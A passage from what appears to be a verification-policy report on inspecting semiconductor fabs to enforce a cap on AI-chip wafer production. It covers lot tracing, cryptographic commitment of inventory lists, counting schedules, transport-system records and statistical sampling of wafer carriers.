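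Each event should also have left a record outside the MES. The sorter keeps its own log of the wafers it moves, the etching tool should have logged an alarm at 09:40, and the transport software should have logged the delivery of FOUP 3046 to the sorter shortly before 11:20. An operator who invented the split at 14:05 to explain three missing wafers would have to forge several of these records within minutes.

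Inspectors can also trace wafers from the floor back to the list. An inspector who stops at FOUP 954 finds three wafers in a lot that did not exist at 06:00 and so is not on the list. The wafers would look undeclared without the record of the split, which lets the inspector trace them to lot 7301 and check that their marks were on the list at the cutoff.

A lot makes three or four step changes in eight hours and about 22 in two days, but few of these change which wafers belong to it. Inspectors need to check only the events that change a lot's membership or carrier, or that move wafers into or out of the fab. Tracing is therefore feasible if the fab records those events for each wafer, which some fabs may not do reliably. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) lists a split lot and a gap in the MES among the events that break the trail, although Siemens sells software to prevent this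 and so has a reason to stress the problem. Cimetrix's *Exposing Hidden Capacity through Material Tracking*, also from a vendor, says that until recently fabs could manage scheduling and delivery by tracking material only by lot or FOUP. If a fab's records show that three wafers left a lot but not which three, inspectors cannot complete the trace, so negotiators would do well to check for this before signing an agreement.

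### Wafers at the edge of the count

It is not always clear whether a wafer belongs on the list. An operator free to decide the unclear cases could leave those wafers out of every category, so the agreement needs a rule for each case before the first count. The rules below are inferences from the definition of WIP and auditing practice, and fabs may record some of these events differently.

| Case | Rule | What inspectors check |
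|---|---|---|
| New wafers not yet started | A wafer joins WIP when the MES opens its lot record. Until then it belongs to a separate stock of blanks | The number of blanks, against deliveries and starts |
| Finished wafers awaiting shipment | They stay in WIP until they physically leave, even if the customer already owns them | The shipping area, and the last departures before the cutoff |
| Lots moving between buildings | The sending building keeps a lot on its list until the receiving building confirms arrival | Every crossing around the cutoff |
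| Lots sent out for a step | They stay on the list, with the name and address of the company that has them | Direct confirmation from that company, and visits |
| Held lots | They stay on the list, with the date and reason for the hold | A larger sample of the oldest holds |
| Scrap | A wafer leaves WIP when staff enter it as scrap, but they keep it under seal until inspectors have seen it | The contents of the sealed bins, against the scrap entries |
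| Test and dummy wafers | They have a list of their own, and a product wafer that becomes a test wafer leaves one list and joins the other | Marks, and a search for product patterns |

The rule for buildings prevents a wafer lot in transit from appearing on both lists or on neither. It works only if inspectors have access to both buildings. If one building is outside the declared boundary, a lot that moves there has left the fab, and inspectors should treat it as a shipment.

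A shortage is easy to hide among lots sent out for a step, because those wafers are supposed to be absent. Auditors have the same difficulty with goods stored in other people's warehouses, and under AS 2510 they ordinarily ask the custodian for written confirmation.

If the goods are a significant share of the company's assets, the PCAOB also expects steps such as a test of how the owner vets the warehouse or a physical count there. A fab agreement could also limit how many lots may be out at once and for how long.

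When engineers put a lot on hold to investigate a fault, it may sit in a stocker for weeks without producing any new tool or transport records. This makes it hard to tell from the records whether the lot still exists. The AUASB wants a company's counting procedures to identify slow-moving, obsolete and damaged items.

Scrap needs the strictest rule. In the monthly balance given earlier, the example fab scrapped 500 wafers. If those were actually good AI wafers with 30 working processors each, false scrap entries could hide the diversion of 15,000 processors a month. Keeping scrapped wafers under seal takes little space, since 500 of them fill only 20 carriers.

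### Committing to the list before the draw

A frozen list is useful only if the fab cannot alter it after learning which lots the inspectors want. The fab could hand over the whole list, as nuclear operators do when they send declarations to the IAEA's mailbox. But that would reveal how much each customer is buying and how well each product is doing. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem, because governments do not want to reveal where all their weapons are.

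Their solution uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or construct a second file with the same hash. The fab can therefore give inspectors the hash at the cutoff and keep the list private. When it later reveals the list, inspectors recalculate the hash and check whether it matches.

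Hashing the list as a single file would force the fab to reveal everything in order to prove anything. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, avoid this with a Merkle tree. Applied to a fab, it would work as follows:

1. The fab writes one entry for each wafer, with its mark, lot, carrier, product and step, and adds a secret random number. Without that number, inspectors could guess likely entries and test each guess against the hash.
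2. It hashes every entry separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.
3. It lodges the root with the inspectors.
4. When inspectors choose a wafer, the fab reveals that entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. If the inspectors' own calculation arrives at the same root, the entry was on the list.

For 120,000 wafers, the tree has 17 levels, because 2<sup>17</sup> is 131,072. Proving one entry takes 17 hashes of 256 bits each, or 544 bytes in total, and reveals nothing about the other wafers.

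Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from the inspectors in the declaration to prove that it is recent. If inspectors issue a number at 05:58 and receive the root at 06:04, the fab must have calculated the root within those six minutes. The number doesn't show when the fab compiled the underlying list, which could have been earlier.

Their design uses North Korea as its example and lays a grid of 151,200 points over the map. Every point has its own place in the tree, whether or not there is a weapons site there. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that entry and show whether it had declared anything there. A fab could reserve a place for every wafer mark it might use in the same way. An inspector who found a wafer on the floor would read its mark, and the fab would have to prove whether that wafer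 was on the list at the cutoff. The fab also could not hide a missing wafer by entering another one twice, because each mark has only one place.

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a random draw that neither side can steer. In its example, a country has 300 missile silos and promises to keep 200 of them empty. The country publishes a hash for each entry on its secret list of empty silos, and every six months a public random number determines which entry it must reveal. The number could come from a lottery or from a service such as the University of Chile's, which uses earthquake signals and other sources. Such a draw would also matter to a fab, whose owner might otherwise suspect inspectors of picking the lots that interest their own country's chip industry.

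The timing in the silo example does not suit a fab. Patton and Podvig would make the selection a day ahead because removing a missile takes many hours of heavy work. A fab moves carriers in minutes, and it might also be able to engrave a missing wafer's mark on a dummy within the hour. Inspectors should therefore go to the chosen carriers straight after the draw, or have somebody watch the carriers until they arrive.

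A hash lodged at 06:00 does not cover later events, so an operator could still invent a split or a breakage to explain why a chosen lot is short. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a way to close this gap. Each warhead has a "passport", and whenever somebody moves or services the warhead, its owner sends the other country a commitment to a new passport entry. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter the history without breaking the chain. The other country can later ask to see selected fields, such as the location or the type of work. An unusual event, such as a blizzard that delays a train beyond the permitted travel time, needs a flag and an explanation.

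In a fab, a wafer that broke at 09:40 would produce a flagged entry at 09:40, more than four hours before inspectors drew the lot. Perry and Zhukov's system has to handle a few updates a day for each country, whereas the example fab would produce 53,000. A computer can easily calculate that many hashes. Perry and Zhukov also attach a mathematical proof to every update to show that it follows the treaty's rules. These proofs take far more computing, but a fab could probably do without them if inspectors were allowed to open entries on demand.

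None of this ensures that a list is true. Perry and Zhukov argue that the American and Russian warhead databases are trustworthy because errors would be dangerous for their owners and a false second set of records would be hard to maintain. A fab likewise cannot run on a false MES, since vehicles would arrive for carriers that were not there. But it could keep an accurate MES and lodge the hash of an edited copy. To catch this, Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, rely on inspectors who compare the revealed entries with the items at the site. Because the fab lodges the hash first, it has to decide on any false entries before it knows where the inspectors will look.

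### How often to count, and with how much notice

An undeclared lot may enter and leave between two counts. If counts happen at random times and average *r* a year, a lot that stays for *T* years is present for *rT* counts on average. The chance that it is present for none is exp(−*rT*), so the chance that it is present for at least one is 1 − exp(−*rT*).

| Random counts a year | Lot present for three months | Rushed lot, present for six weeks |
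|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 12% |
| 4 | 63% | 39% |
| 12 | 95% | 78% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 95% |

The right-hand column matters because fabs can finish a lot much sooner by giving it priority at every tool. Inspectors may also miss a lot that is present during a count, because they open only some of the carriers. If each count has a probability *p* of exposing the lot, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−*rpT*). With monthly counts, a *p* of 10 percent lowers the chance of exposing a three-month lot from 95 to 26 percent.

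Four counts at fixed three-month intervals would coincide with every three-month lot, rather than 63 percent of them, but the fab would know the dates and could take the lot out of the building for the day. A compromise is to count on one random day in each quarter. A lot that starts at an arbitrary time and stays for three months would then have an 83 percent chance of being present for a count.

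An operator can lower the risk of a lot being counted by timing its start. If the quarter's count falls in the first week, the operator knows there won't be another for the next twelve weeks. A lot started the day after the count would be at risk for only about a week of the next quarter, which gives it a roughly one in thirteen chance of being counted. Fully random counts leave no such gap, because the date of the last count doesn't help predict the next. An agreement could combine the two, with one count in each quarter and a few more that might come at any time.

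Short notice helps keep a count a surprise. When IAEA inspectors are already inspecting a site, the agency can request "complementary access" to another place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The PCAOB fraud standard suggests unannounced counts at certain locations if there is a risk that someone has falsified stock quantities. Two hours would be long notice in a fab, where the overhead transport could clear a whole stocker in that time. Inspectors who live near the plant and already have their cleanroom training could arrive with almost no notice.

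The notice period would matter less if the fab lodged a new root every hour, as it would with the hourly mailbox lists described earlier. Inspectors could arrive at 06:20 and announce that the cutoff was 06:00. Staff could still move wafers, but every move would have to fit both the 06:00 list and the chained records since then.

### Fabs that could lend each other wafers

Suppose one fab has lost 1,250 wafers, enough to fill 50 carriers, and a second fab under the same owner has its full stock. Inspectors count the first fab on Monday and the second on Thursday. If a truck brings 50 full carriers from the second fab to the first on Sunday and returns them on Tuesday, both counts come out right. The IAEA counters this kind of borrowing by inspecting facilities simultaneously or within a short period of each other.

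Wafer marks make borrowing harder. Borrowed wafers carry the second fab's marks, so the first fab would have to put those marks on its own list, and inspectors who read them in both places could spot the duplicates. The risk of missing borrowed wafers is greatest where inspectors count carriers without opening them, or where the fab tracks test and dummy wafers only by the box. Hashed lists make duplicates harder to find too, because inspectors see only the entries they have asked to open. Inspectors could address this by asking each fab to prove that its list contains none of the marks found in the other.

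How close together the counts must be depends on how long it takes to move wafers between the plants. Two buildings with a wafer bridge need the same cutoff to the minute, and inspectors at the bridge. Fabs in the same city need counts within a few hours of each other, since staff have to pack the carriers, drive them across town and bring them into a cleanroom. For plants on different continents, the same day is probably enough. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA may use short-notice random inspections instead of simultaneous ones. Doing the same under a fab agreement would avoid the expense of sending full teams to every plant at once. The fabs would have to submit their lists at the same times, and none of them could know which would be inspected next.

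A fab could also hide undeclared wafers by sending them to a sister plant while inspectors search its floor. Counting both plants at the same time would reveal them, but not if they were in a rented warehouse or on a truck in the car park, so inspectors would have to watch the gates from the moment they announced the count.

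## Testing the storage and transport records

The frozen list gives a position for each of the example fab's 6,000 FOUPs, which inspectors can check in person. Readers identify a FOUP only when it arrives at certain points, and the software otherwise lists it as being where the last machine put it. The recorded position will therefore be wrong if a reader missed an arrival or somebody moved the FOUP by hand.

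### One move, event by event

Suppose that at noon FOUP 3046, which held most of lot 7301 in the tracing example, has to go from a stocker to a cleaning tool. Wang, Lee and Hsu (2011), in *Automated material handling system and method*, describe much of the sequence in a patent that belongs to TSMC. Fabs divide the work between their computers in different ways, but a typical move would go roughly like this:

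1. When the FOUP enters the stocker, the stocker's own computer reads its identity code, logs the arrival, chooses a shelf and records which one.
2. The stocker's computer sends a request to move the FOUP out, and the MES chooses the destination. If the cleaning tool is busy, the FOUP goes to an overhead buffer instead.
3. The MES sends an instruction to the transport software, which the industry calls the material control system. This assigns a vehicle.
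4. The crane brings the FOUP to the stocker's port. The vehicle and the port exchange signals to confirm that both are ready, and the vehicle lifts the FOUP.
5. Above the cleaning tool, the vehicle exchanges the same kind of signals with the load port and lowers the FOUP onto it.
6. The load port reads the FOUP's tag, and the MES compares the identity with the one it expected. The port then opens the door and takes the slot map, which the MES also checks.
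7. The MES and the transport software each record the new position.

A vehicle takes 20 to 25 seconds to place or retrieve a FOUP, according to *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization*, an early-2000s article by Bonora and Feindel, who worked at an automation supplier. At the example fab's pace of 37 moves a minute, each with a pickup and a delivery, about 28 handoffs are under way at any moment. During a handoff, the records of the two machines involved may briefly differ on which machine has the FOUP.

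The stockers in TSMC's patent read barcodes, but many fabs use radio tags, which can be read without a line of sight. Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count* describes an IBM fab that reads a FOUP's tag each time the FOUP receives a new set of wafers, then links the FOUP to those wafers in a database. "We know exactly where every FOUP is," IBM's Hartswick told the magazine. That is a fair description of a good tracking system on a normal day, but inspectors also have to plan for days when the system doesn't work normally.

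### What the standards offer an inspector

The messages in a move follow standards from SEMI, an international trade association for chip manufacturing. The most important here are E82, E84, E87 and E88. E82 covers transport vehicles (SEMI, 1999), and SEMI first published the other three in the same year.

| Standard | Subject | What inspectors could ask for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI E82 | Overhead transport and other vehicles | The state of each vehicle, carrier and transfer command, with events and alarms | How the transport system works internally |
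| SEMI E84 | The handoff between a vehicle and a port | Signals that mark the handoff and any errors in it | The carrier's identity |
| SEMI E87 | Load ports, and storage inside tools | Checks of carrier identity and slot map, and whether a port was in manual or automated mode | Where the carrier goes after it leaves the tool |
| SEMI E88 | Stockers | The state of each crane, carrier and transfer command, with events and alarms | How the stocker works internally |

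E88 is probably the most useful standard for a count. *SEMI E88*, an explainer by the software supplier PDF Solutions, lists individual shelf positions among the things a stocker reports on. Inspectors could therefore get a shelf-by-shelf inventory from each stocker and compare it with the MES records. Some fabs may use a newer SEMI standard, E153, which combines transport and storage, so an agreement should specify the required data and not just a standard number.

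According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard*, every fab that makes chips on 300-millimetre wafers requires E87. If so, inspectors could use much the same software to analyse load port records in different countries. They would still need each fab to keep the records, because a standard for sending a message does not ensure that anyone stores it. The problem is most obvious with E84. Its signals pass directly between the vehicle and the port, without the factory's central computer managing the exchange, and they are gone within seconds unless one of the machines logs them.

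### Ordinary errors in the records

Fabs have been losing carriers for decades. Huang and Liao (2000), in *Method and apparatus for tracking mobile work-in-process parts*, another TSMC patent, explain that stockers used to read a carrier's tag only at the entrance. If the crane then put the carrier on the wrong shelf, a message failed or a worker intervened, the software lost track of it and staff had to search the stockers by hand. Huang and Liao put a reader on the crane, which can then read the tag whenever it stores or retrieves a carrier and can also search every shelf for a missing one.

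A tag may be damaged, or the reader may be out of order. According to *Container E87 No Carrier Read*, Critical Manufacturing's documentation for its commercial MES, a carrier at a load port whose reader is unavailable normally waits for instructions from the MES. If the fab has switched on a bypass setting, the carrier's identity counts as verified although no machine has read it. The bypass can keep production going, but it would also let an unidentified FOUP into a tool. PDF Solutions notes that E87 equipment reports when a reader becomes available or unavailable, so inspectors should ask when each port's bypass was on and compare the answer with those reports.

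The software also checks whether a carrier belongs at the port. According to Critical Manufacturing's *Runtime Behavior*, a carrier at an input port must contain material that is at a valid step for that port. If the carrier fails this check, the MES puts it on hold and, where the fab has automated transport, creates a job to remove it. The list of carriers on hold is a good place for inspectors to start, because it should include many of the FOUPs whose records the fab itself considers wrong.

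Two carriers may have the same identity, for example because staff programmed a replacement tag incorrectly. This could distort a count more than an unreadable tag would, since a database with one entry for each identity can record only one of the two carriers. Stocker software commonly gives the second carrier a temporary name and raises an alarm. A search for temporary names would reveal both duplicates and failed readings, unless staff had already corrected the names by hand before the count.

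Manual moves cause a different kind of gap. Bonora and Feindel point out that a 25-wafer FOUP is too heavy for operators to handle routinely, but load ports still have a manual mode, and people still move carriers on trolleys. In *RFID Trolley for Wafer Lot Tracking and Traceability*, HERMOS argues that manual transport remains part of daily work even in highly automated fabs and can leave gaps in the records. HERMOS makes a trolley that reads tags and reports to the MES, so it has a commercial reason to stress this. Older plants rely more on people. Ben-Salem, Yugma and colleagues (2017), in *A Simulation-Based Approach for an Effective AMHS Design*, describe an STMicroelectronics fab for 200-millimetre wafers where operators carried the lots and stored them on shelves.

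The last common error is a shelf that the software lists as empty but that holds a FOUP. If a crane tried to put a second FOUP there, the two could collide, so storage systems often have sensors to prevent this. The patent *Robotic storage buffer system for substrate carrier pods* describes a presence sensor at every storage location, as does Fosnight (2015), in *Automated Mechanical Handling Systems for Integrated Circuit Fabrication*, in a design for wafer carriers. When the sensor and the database disagree, the system usually stops the transfer, raises an alarm and sends the carrier to another shelf. Inspectors can compare all the positions where a sensor detects something with all those that the database lists as full.

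Fabs do not appear to publish how often these errors happen. Kang and Gershwin (2004) warn in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* that a computer's stock figures may not match the physical stock, but they are writing about inventory systems in general. Suppose readers fail once in every 10,000 moves. The example fab makes about 53,000 moves a day, so it would have around five unreadable tags a day, and staff would probably resolve most of them within hours. Finding three unreadable tags in a survey would then be unremarkable, but finding fifty would need an explanation.

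Inspectors could replace this guess with the fab's own rate if they had several months of its alarm records. They should get these records before the first count, because an operator with something to hide would benefit from a reputation for messy records. A sudden increase in errors shortly before a count would be suspicious for the same reason.

### Reading every carrier

Inspectors can try to read the identity of every carrier in the fab, dividing the work by location. The example fab has 3,360 product carriers in storage. The calculation below assumes that its 1,200 empty, test and dummy carriers are also in storage, for a total of 4,560, and that half of these are in 15 stockers with 200 shelves each and half are on 3,000 overhead buffer positions. Bonora and Feindel report that large stockers at the time usually had room for 150 to 250 carriers. The assumed number of buffer positions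 may be low, since Ben-Salem and colleagues found that a single photolithography workshop would need about 760.

A crane with a reader of the kind Huang and Liao describe could scan a stocker's 200 shelves in 33 minutes, at ten seconds a shelf, and all 15 cranes can work at the same time. Without such a reader, the crane has to bring each FOUP to the port and take it back. Wang and colleagues write that moving a wafer into or out of a large stocker may take three to four minutes. With 152 carriers in each stocker and two moves for each carrier, the survey would take 15 to 20 hours, during which the cranes could do nothing else. Fixing a small camera or reader to each crane before the count would be much better.

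Inspectors can see the FOUPs on the overhead buffers from below, though they may need a lift or a pole to read them. At one position a minute each, 20 inspectors would need two and a half hours. If tags or printed labels could be read from the rail, a fab could instead mount readers on ten of its vehicles, which would finish in 50 minutes at ten seconds a position.

If a lot spends 5 percent of its time between steps in transport, its average trip lasts about six and a half minutes, so inspectors can read nearly all the FOUPs on vehicles as they arrive. At the load ports, 20 inspectors could read 1,200 FOUPs in an hour. Some tools also store FOUPs inside, out of sight. These tools would have to bring them back to a port or have a window through which inspectors could read them.

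FOUPs will move during the survey, which would miss any that leave an unread stocker for one already scanned. To prevent this, inspectors can keep each stocker closed while its crane scans and record the time of every reading. They can then use the movement records to work back to the cutoff, as they do for lots.

The survey will produce some mismatches, and a fair procedure needs to allow for innocent ones.

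| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| A listed carrier does not turn up | It is in a washing machine or on a trolley | Give the fab a short deadline to produce it |
| A carrier turns up that is not on the list | It is new, or its tag is unreadable | Seal it and open it |
| A listed carrier is in the wrong place | It moved after the cutoff, or a crane misplaced it | Check the records of its last moves |
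| Two carriers have the same identity | Somebody programmed a tag incorrectly | Hold both and compare their contents with the list |

Even a perfect match would only establish that the declared carriers exist, so inspectors also have to open some of them.

### Checking in both directions

If the survey uses the fab's own cranes and readers, inspectors need to check the results in person. They can pick carriers at random from the list and go to see them, or pick positions at random on the floor and look up what they find there in the list.

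Inspectors need to check the list against the floor and the floor against the list. Suppose a very small fab lists FOUPs 1, 2, 3 and 4 but actually has FOUPs 2, 3, 4 and 5. An inspector who draws from the list may discover that FOUP 1 is missing, but can never draw FOUP 5 because it isn't listed. An inspector who starts from the floor may find FOUP 5, but won't notice that FOUP 1 is missing. A complete and honest survey would expose both errors, which makes it worth the trouble, but a survey that leaves out FOUP 5's shelf would miss FOUP 5, just as the list does.

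The draw for the check from the floor must include positions that the records list as empty. The example fab has 6,000 storage positions holding 4,560 carriers, so 1,440 should be empty. An operator who kept undeclared FOUPs in storage would have to put them in some of those positions. If inspectors drew only from positions that the software lists as full, they would just be checking the list again and would miss those FOUPs. Empty positions are also easy to check, since an inspector can look along a row of overhead buffers and compare the gaps with the map without reading any tags.

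Inspections of exported AI chips mainly start from the list of reported chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips in a data centre with those reported to the US export control agency. This suits export controls, where the main concern is chips leaving the building. Inspectors verifying a production cap must also look for extra wafers inside the fab, and that half of their work has no close counterpart in inspections of exported chips.

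### If the fab controls all the software

The inspected operator owns the MES, the transport software, the readers and the sensors, so it could install a filter that removes chosen FOUPs from every list and export. The positions for the random draw would come from the same software, which could leave out the shelves holding those FOUPs.

Inspectors could bring their own tag readers. SEMI publishes the radio specification for one common type of carrier tag in E144, so inspectors would not need the fab's equipment to read it. These tags work at a low frequency, 134.2 kilohertz, so the reader has to be close to each FOUP. An independent reader is a good defence against a false database, but not against a false tag. E144 also covers writing to tags, so staff could copy a missing FOUP's identity onto a spare one.

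This kind of substitution is a realistic worry. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. To satisfy inspectors, the conspirators allegedly replaced servers they had already shipped with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet, look for tampering with labels and test whether the equipment works. In a fab, the nearest equivalent to testing the equipment is opening the FOUP.

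Inspectors could check FOUP movements by installing cameras at the ports of each stocker, counting the FOUPs that go in and out, and comparing the total with the stocker's log. The cameras would not need to film the process tools. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals in nuclear plants, so this is one of the better-tested methods. But the inspectors must control the cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video below a physical visit partly because an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage.

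Inspectors could also ask for the logs of the crane controllers, the small computers that drive the cranes. A crane can't fetch a FOUP without its controller running the motors and registering where it stopped. If the logs showed that a crane had carried a load to a shelf the MES listed as empty, inspectors would know to check that shelf. But E88 doesn't define a stocker's internal operation, so the log format would vary between manufacturers, and some controllers may overwrite their logs after a few days. No inspection regime appears to have used crane logs. The closest precedent is Georges Besse II, the French enrichment plant, where readings from the operator's scales go to a server in the inspectors' custody.

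Comparing separately kept logs is more familiar, since IAEA inspectors already do it with a nuclear plant's records. The vehicle, the port, the transport software and the MES may each record a FOUP's move, so an operator who deletes a lot from the MES alone would leave a delivery in the vehicle's log that the MES doesn't explain. Comparing totals would not be precise enough to reveal this, because a single lot makes only about 11 of the fab's 53,000 moves a day. Inspectors have to match the logs event by event, which a computer can do in minutes.

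Comparing the four logs works well against an improvised cover-up, particularly if the fab has to commit to its records every hour. It works much less well against a deception planned from the start, since one filter could remove the same FOUP from all four logs as they are written. If a single team administers every server and can edit all the logs, four matching records may be little better evidence than one. Copies held by the equipment's manufacturers would be better evidence, where the fab allows manufacturers to collect them.

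None of these checks covers a FOUP that the automated system never handles. Inspectors therefore have to walk through the building with its design drawings and look for storage that is not on the fab's map. The IAEA has long done this and calls it design information verification. In a fab, inspectors would measure rooms, look behind partitions and follow the overhead rails to every end. They would also visit maintenance areas, the floors above and below the cleanroom, and any room with a door wide enough for a trolley.

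The hidden store could be small. A FOUP measures roughly 40 centimetres along each side, so a rack four metres long and two metres high could hold about 40 FOUPs, or 1,000 wafers. Wang and colleagues' smaller stockers are half a metre wide and 0.9 metres high, and can stand next to the tools. However, unfinished wafers may deteriorate in ordinary air, and storage positions like Fosnight's have a gas nozzle for each carrier. A long-term store for such wafers might need a gas supply, and inspectors could look for the pipes.

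The wafers in a hidden rack also have to return to the tools for their next steps. Without the overhead transport, staff would have to carry each FOUP to a load port perhaps hundreds of times. E87 equipment reports when a port is in manual mode. A highly automated fab needs few manual loads, so inspectors could list them all and ask which lot each load was for. They could also put their own cameras over the ports that staff load by hand most often.

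## Deciding how many carriers to open

Inspectors would not have time to open all 6,000 carriers in the example fab, but they can open a random sample if they accept some risk of missing a violation. The sample size depends mainly on the goal quantity, which is the number of missing, swapped or undeclared wafers that the count should be able to detect.

### Choosing a goal quantity

The IAEA bases its significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, on the material needed to make one bomb, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. AI chips have no such threshold, because more chips do more work and the amount of computing needed for a given result changes as algorithms improve.

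Negotiators would first need to convert wafers into accelerators, the industry's name for AI processors:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the AI industry's wafer use, gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent for dies made with advanced processes and 95 to 99 percent for the packaging used in chips such as the H100. At those die yields, 30 to 51 of the roughly 60 H100 dies on a wafer would work. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) instead counts 72 dies on a wafer, with 59 defects among them. If the defects fell at random, about 32 dies would have none, and the manufacturer could sell some of the others with the faulty parts switched off.

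Five hundred wafers would therefore make roughly 14,000 to 25,000 H100s. Lockwood, a specialist in high-performance computing, notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin processors each combine two dies of about the largest size a scanner can print. The same wafers would make at most 7,000 to 12,500 of those, though each is much more powerful than an H100.

The calculations below use a goal quantity of 500 wafers, or 0.4 percent of the example fab's stock. This is a policy choice, and a fairly lenient one. At 30 good dies per wafer, 500 wafers would yield 15,000 H100s, which could reach the training ceiling in the 2025 draft agreement in about 19 hours. The draft limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100s, about half a wafer's output. But with a goal quantity of one wafer, or even one carrier, inspectors would have to open nearly every carrier.

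### From the goal quantity to a sample size

Suppose that *d* of the fab's *N* carriers are false, meaning that their contents differ from the list, and that inspectors open *n* carriers at random. Any particular false carrier has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. If the false carriers escaped independently of each other, the chance that all of them escaped would be (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Inspectors set this equal to β, the risk they accept of missing them all, and solve for *n*:

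*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>), rounded up

This is the IAEA's basic formula for sample sizes. It is an approximation, because inspectors do not open the same carrier twice. If one false carrier has escaped, the sample must come from the other *N* − 1, which makes the next one slightly less likely to escape. The exact chance of missing all of them comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

β = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

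Every factor after the first is smaller than (*N* − *n*)/*N*, so the approximation overstates the risk and leads inspectors to open slightly too many carriers. At a β of 5 percent, the excess is at most one or two. In *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Piepel and Brouns (1982) give an example with 100 containers, ten of them false, and a β of 10 percent. Their more precise calculation gives a sample of 20, and the approximation gives 21.

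The approximation is therefore safe if inspectors draw carriers at random from a complete list and recognise a false one when they open it. If either condition fails, the exact formula is no safer.

The next table applies the formula to the example fab's 4,800 product carriers, with a β of 5 percent. It assumes that the operator has emptied whole carriers or filled them with dummies.

| Goal quantity (wafers) | False carriers | Carriers to open |
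|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4,560 |
| 100 | 4 | 2,531 |
| 500 | 20 | 668 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 347 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 72 |

Inspectors could also open fewer carriers by accepting a higher risk of missing false ones. The IAEA commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection. If 20 carriers were false, inspectors would need to open 54, 164 or 522 carriers, respectively, to reach those levels.

Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off. *Independent Verification of a Material Balance at a LEU Fuel Fabrication Plant* (Sorenson, McSweeney and colleagues, 1977) describes a plan for inspecting a plant with about 74,000 new items in its inventory. Inspectors had to test 49 items for a 50 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 kilograms of uranium were missing, and 1,096 for a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss of 1,000 kilograms. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies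 similar reasoning to finished chips whose memory logs could reveal a forbidden training run. Among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to sample about 24,300 a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, but only 60 to catch one about 400 times larger.

An operator might try to stay below the goal quantity by taking 125 wafers, or five carriers, before each of four counts. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. A sample of 668 carriers has a 47 percent chance of missing all five false ones. The chance of missing a new group of five at all four counts is 5 percent, the same as the chance of missing 20 false carriers at a single count. Splitting the theft therefore gives the operator no advantage over the year, provided that each false carrier is still on the list at the next count.

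### Whole carriers or scattered wafers

The operator can also distribute the same 500 wafers in different ways.

| Distribution of the 500 false wafers | False carriers | Carriers to open | By the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in each carrier | 20 | 668 | 667 |
| 5 in each carrier | 100 | 142 | 141 |
| 1 in each carrier | 500 | 29 | 28 |

If only 20 carriers are false, inspectors need to open many carriers to find one of them, but a brief look at each is enough. The slot map shows if a carrier is empty, and if it is full of dummies, the mark on any one wafer will reveal that. If 500 carriers each hold one false wafer, almost any sample will include one of those carriers, but inspectors must read all 25 marks in it to be sure of finding the false wafer. Inspectors don't know which kind of cheating to expect, so they need to do many quick checks and a few thorough ones.

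An operator who knew that inspectors would combine 668 slot maps with 29 full readings could put dummies in ten slots of each of 50 carriers. All the slot maps would look normal, and the full readings would have only a 26 percent chance of including one of the 50. Inspectors can guard against this by also reading the mark of one randomly chosen wafer in each of the other 639 carriers. The chance of detection is then about 95 percent or higher for every distribution in the table, and for those in between. The whole plan takes 1,364 wafer readings, whereas reading every wafer in 668 full carriers would take 16,700.

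Single readings work well because they amount to sampling wafers instead of carriers. If inspectors drew wafers from all 120,000, they would need 717 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 500 false wafers, no matter how the operator had distributed the false ones. Sorenson and colleagues found something similar for fuel rods, which the plant bundles into assemblies. For goal quantities above 1,000 kilograms, inspectors had to test about the same number of items whether they chose rods or whole assemblies.

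These figures depend on the marks being genuine. Someone could defeat both checks by engraving a missing wafer's mark on a dummy, so inspectors would have to examine some wafers more closely.

### Grouping the carriers

The 1,200 carriers that the fab declares as empty, or as holding test and dummy wafers, need their own sample. Inspectors who drew only from the list of product carriers could not find product wafers hidden in these carriers. If 20 of the 1,200 are falsely declared, the formula gives a sample of 1,200 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>), or 167 carriers, which brings the total to 835.

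A single sample of 835 from all 6,000 carriers would have the same overall chance of including at least one of 20 false ones. But the number from the smaller group would vary randomly, and the two groups need different checks. In a product carrier, inspectors look for wafers that should be there, while in a carrier declared empty, any wafer is a mismatch. Inspectors might also want to open more of the carriers that hold test and dummy wafers, which may have less detailed records, without changing the rest of the plan.

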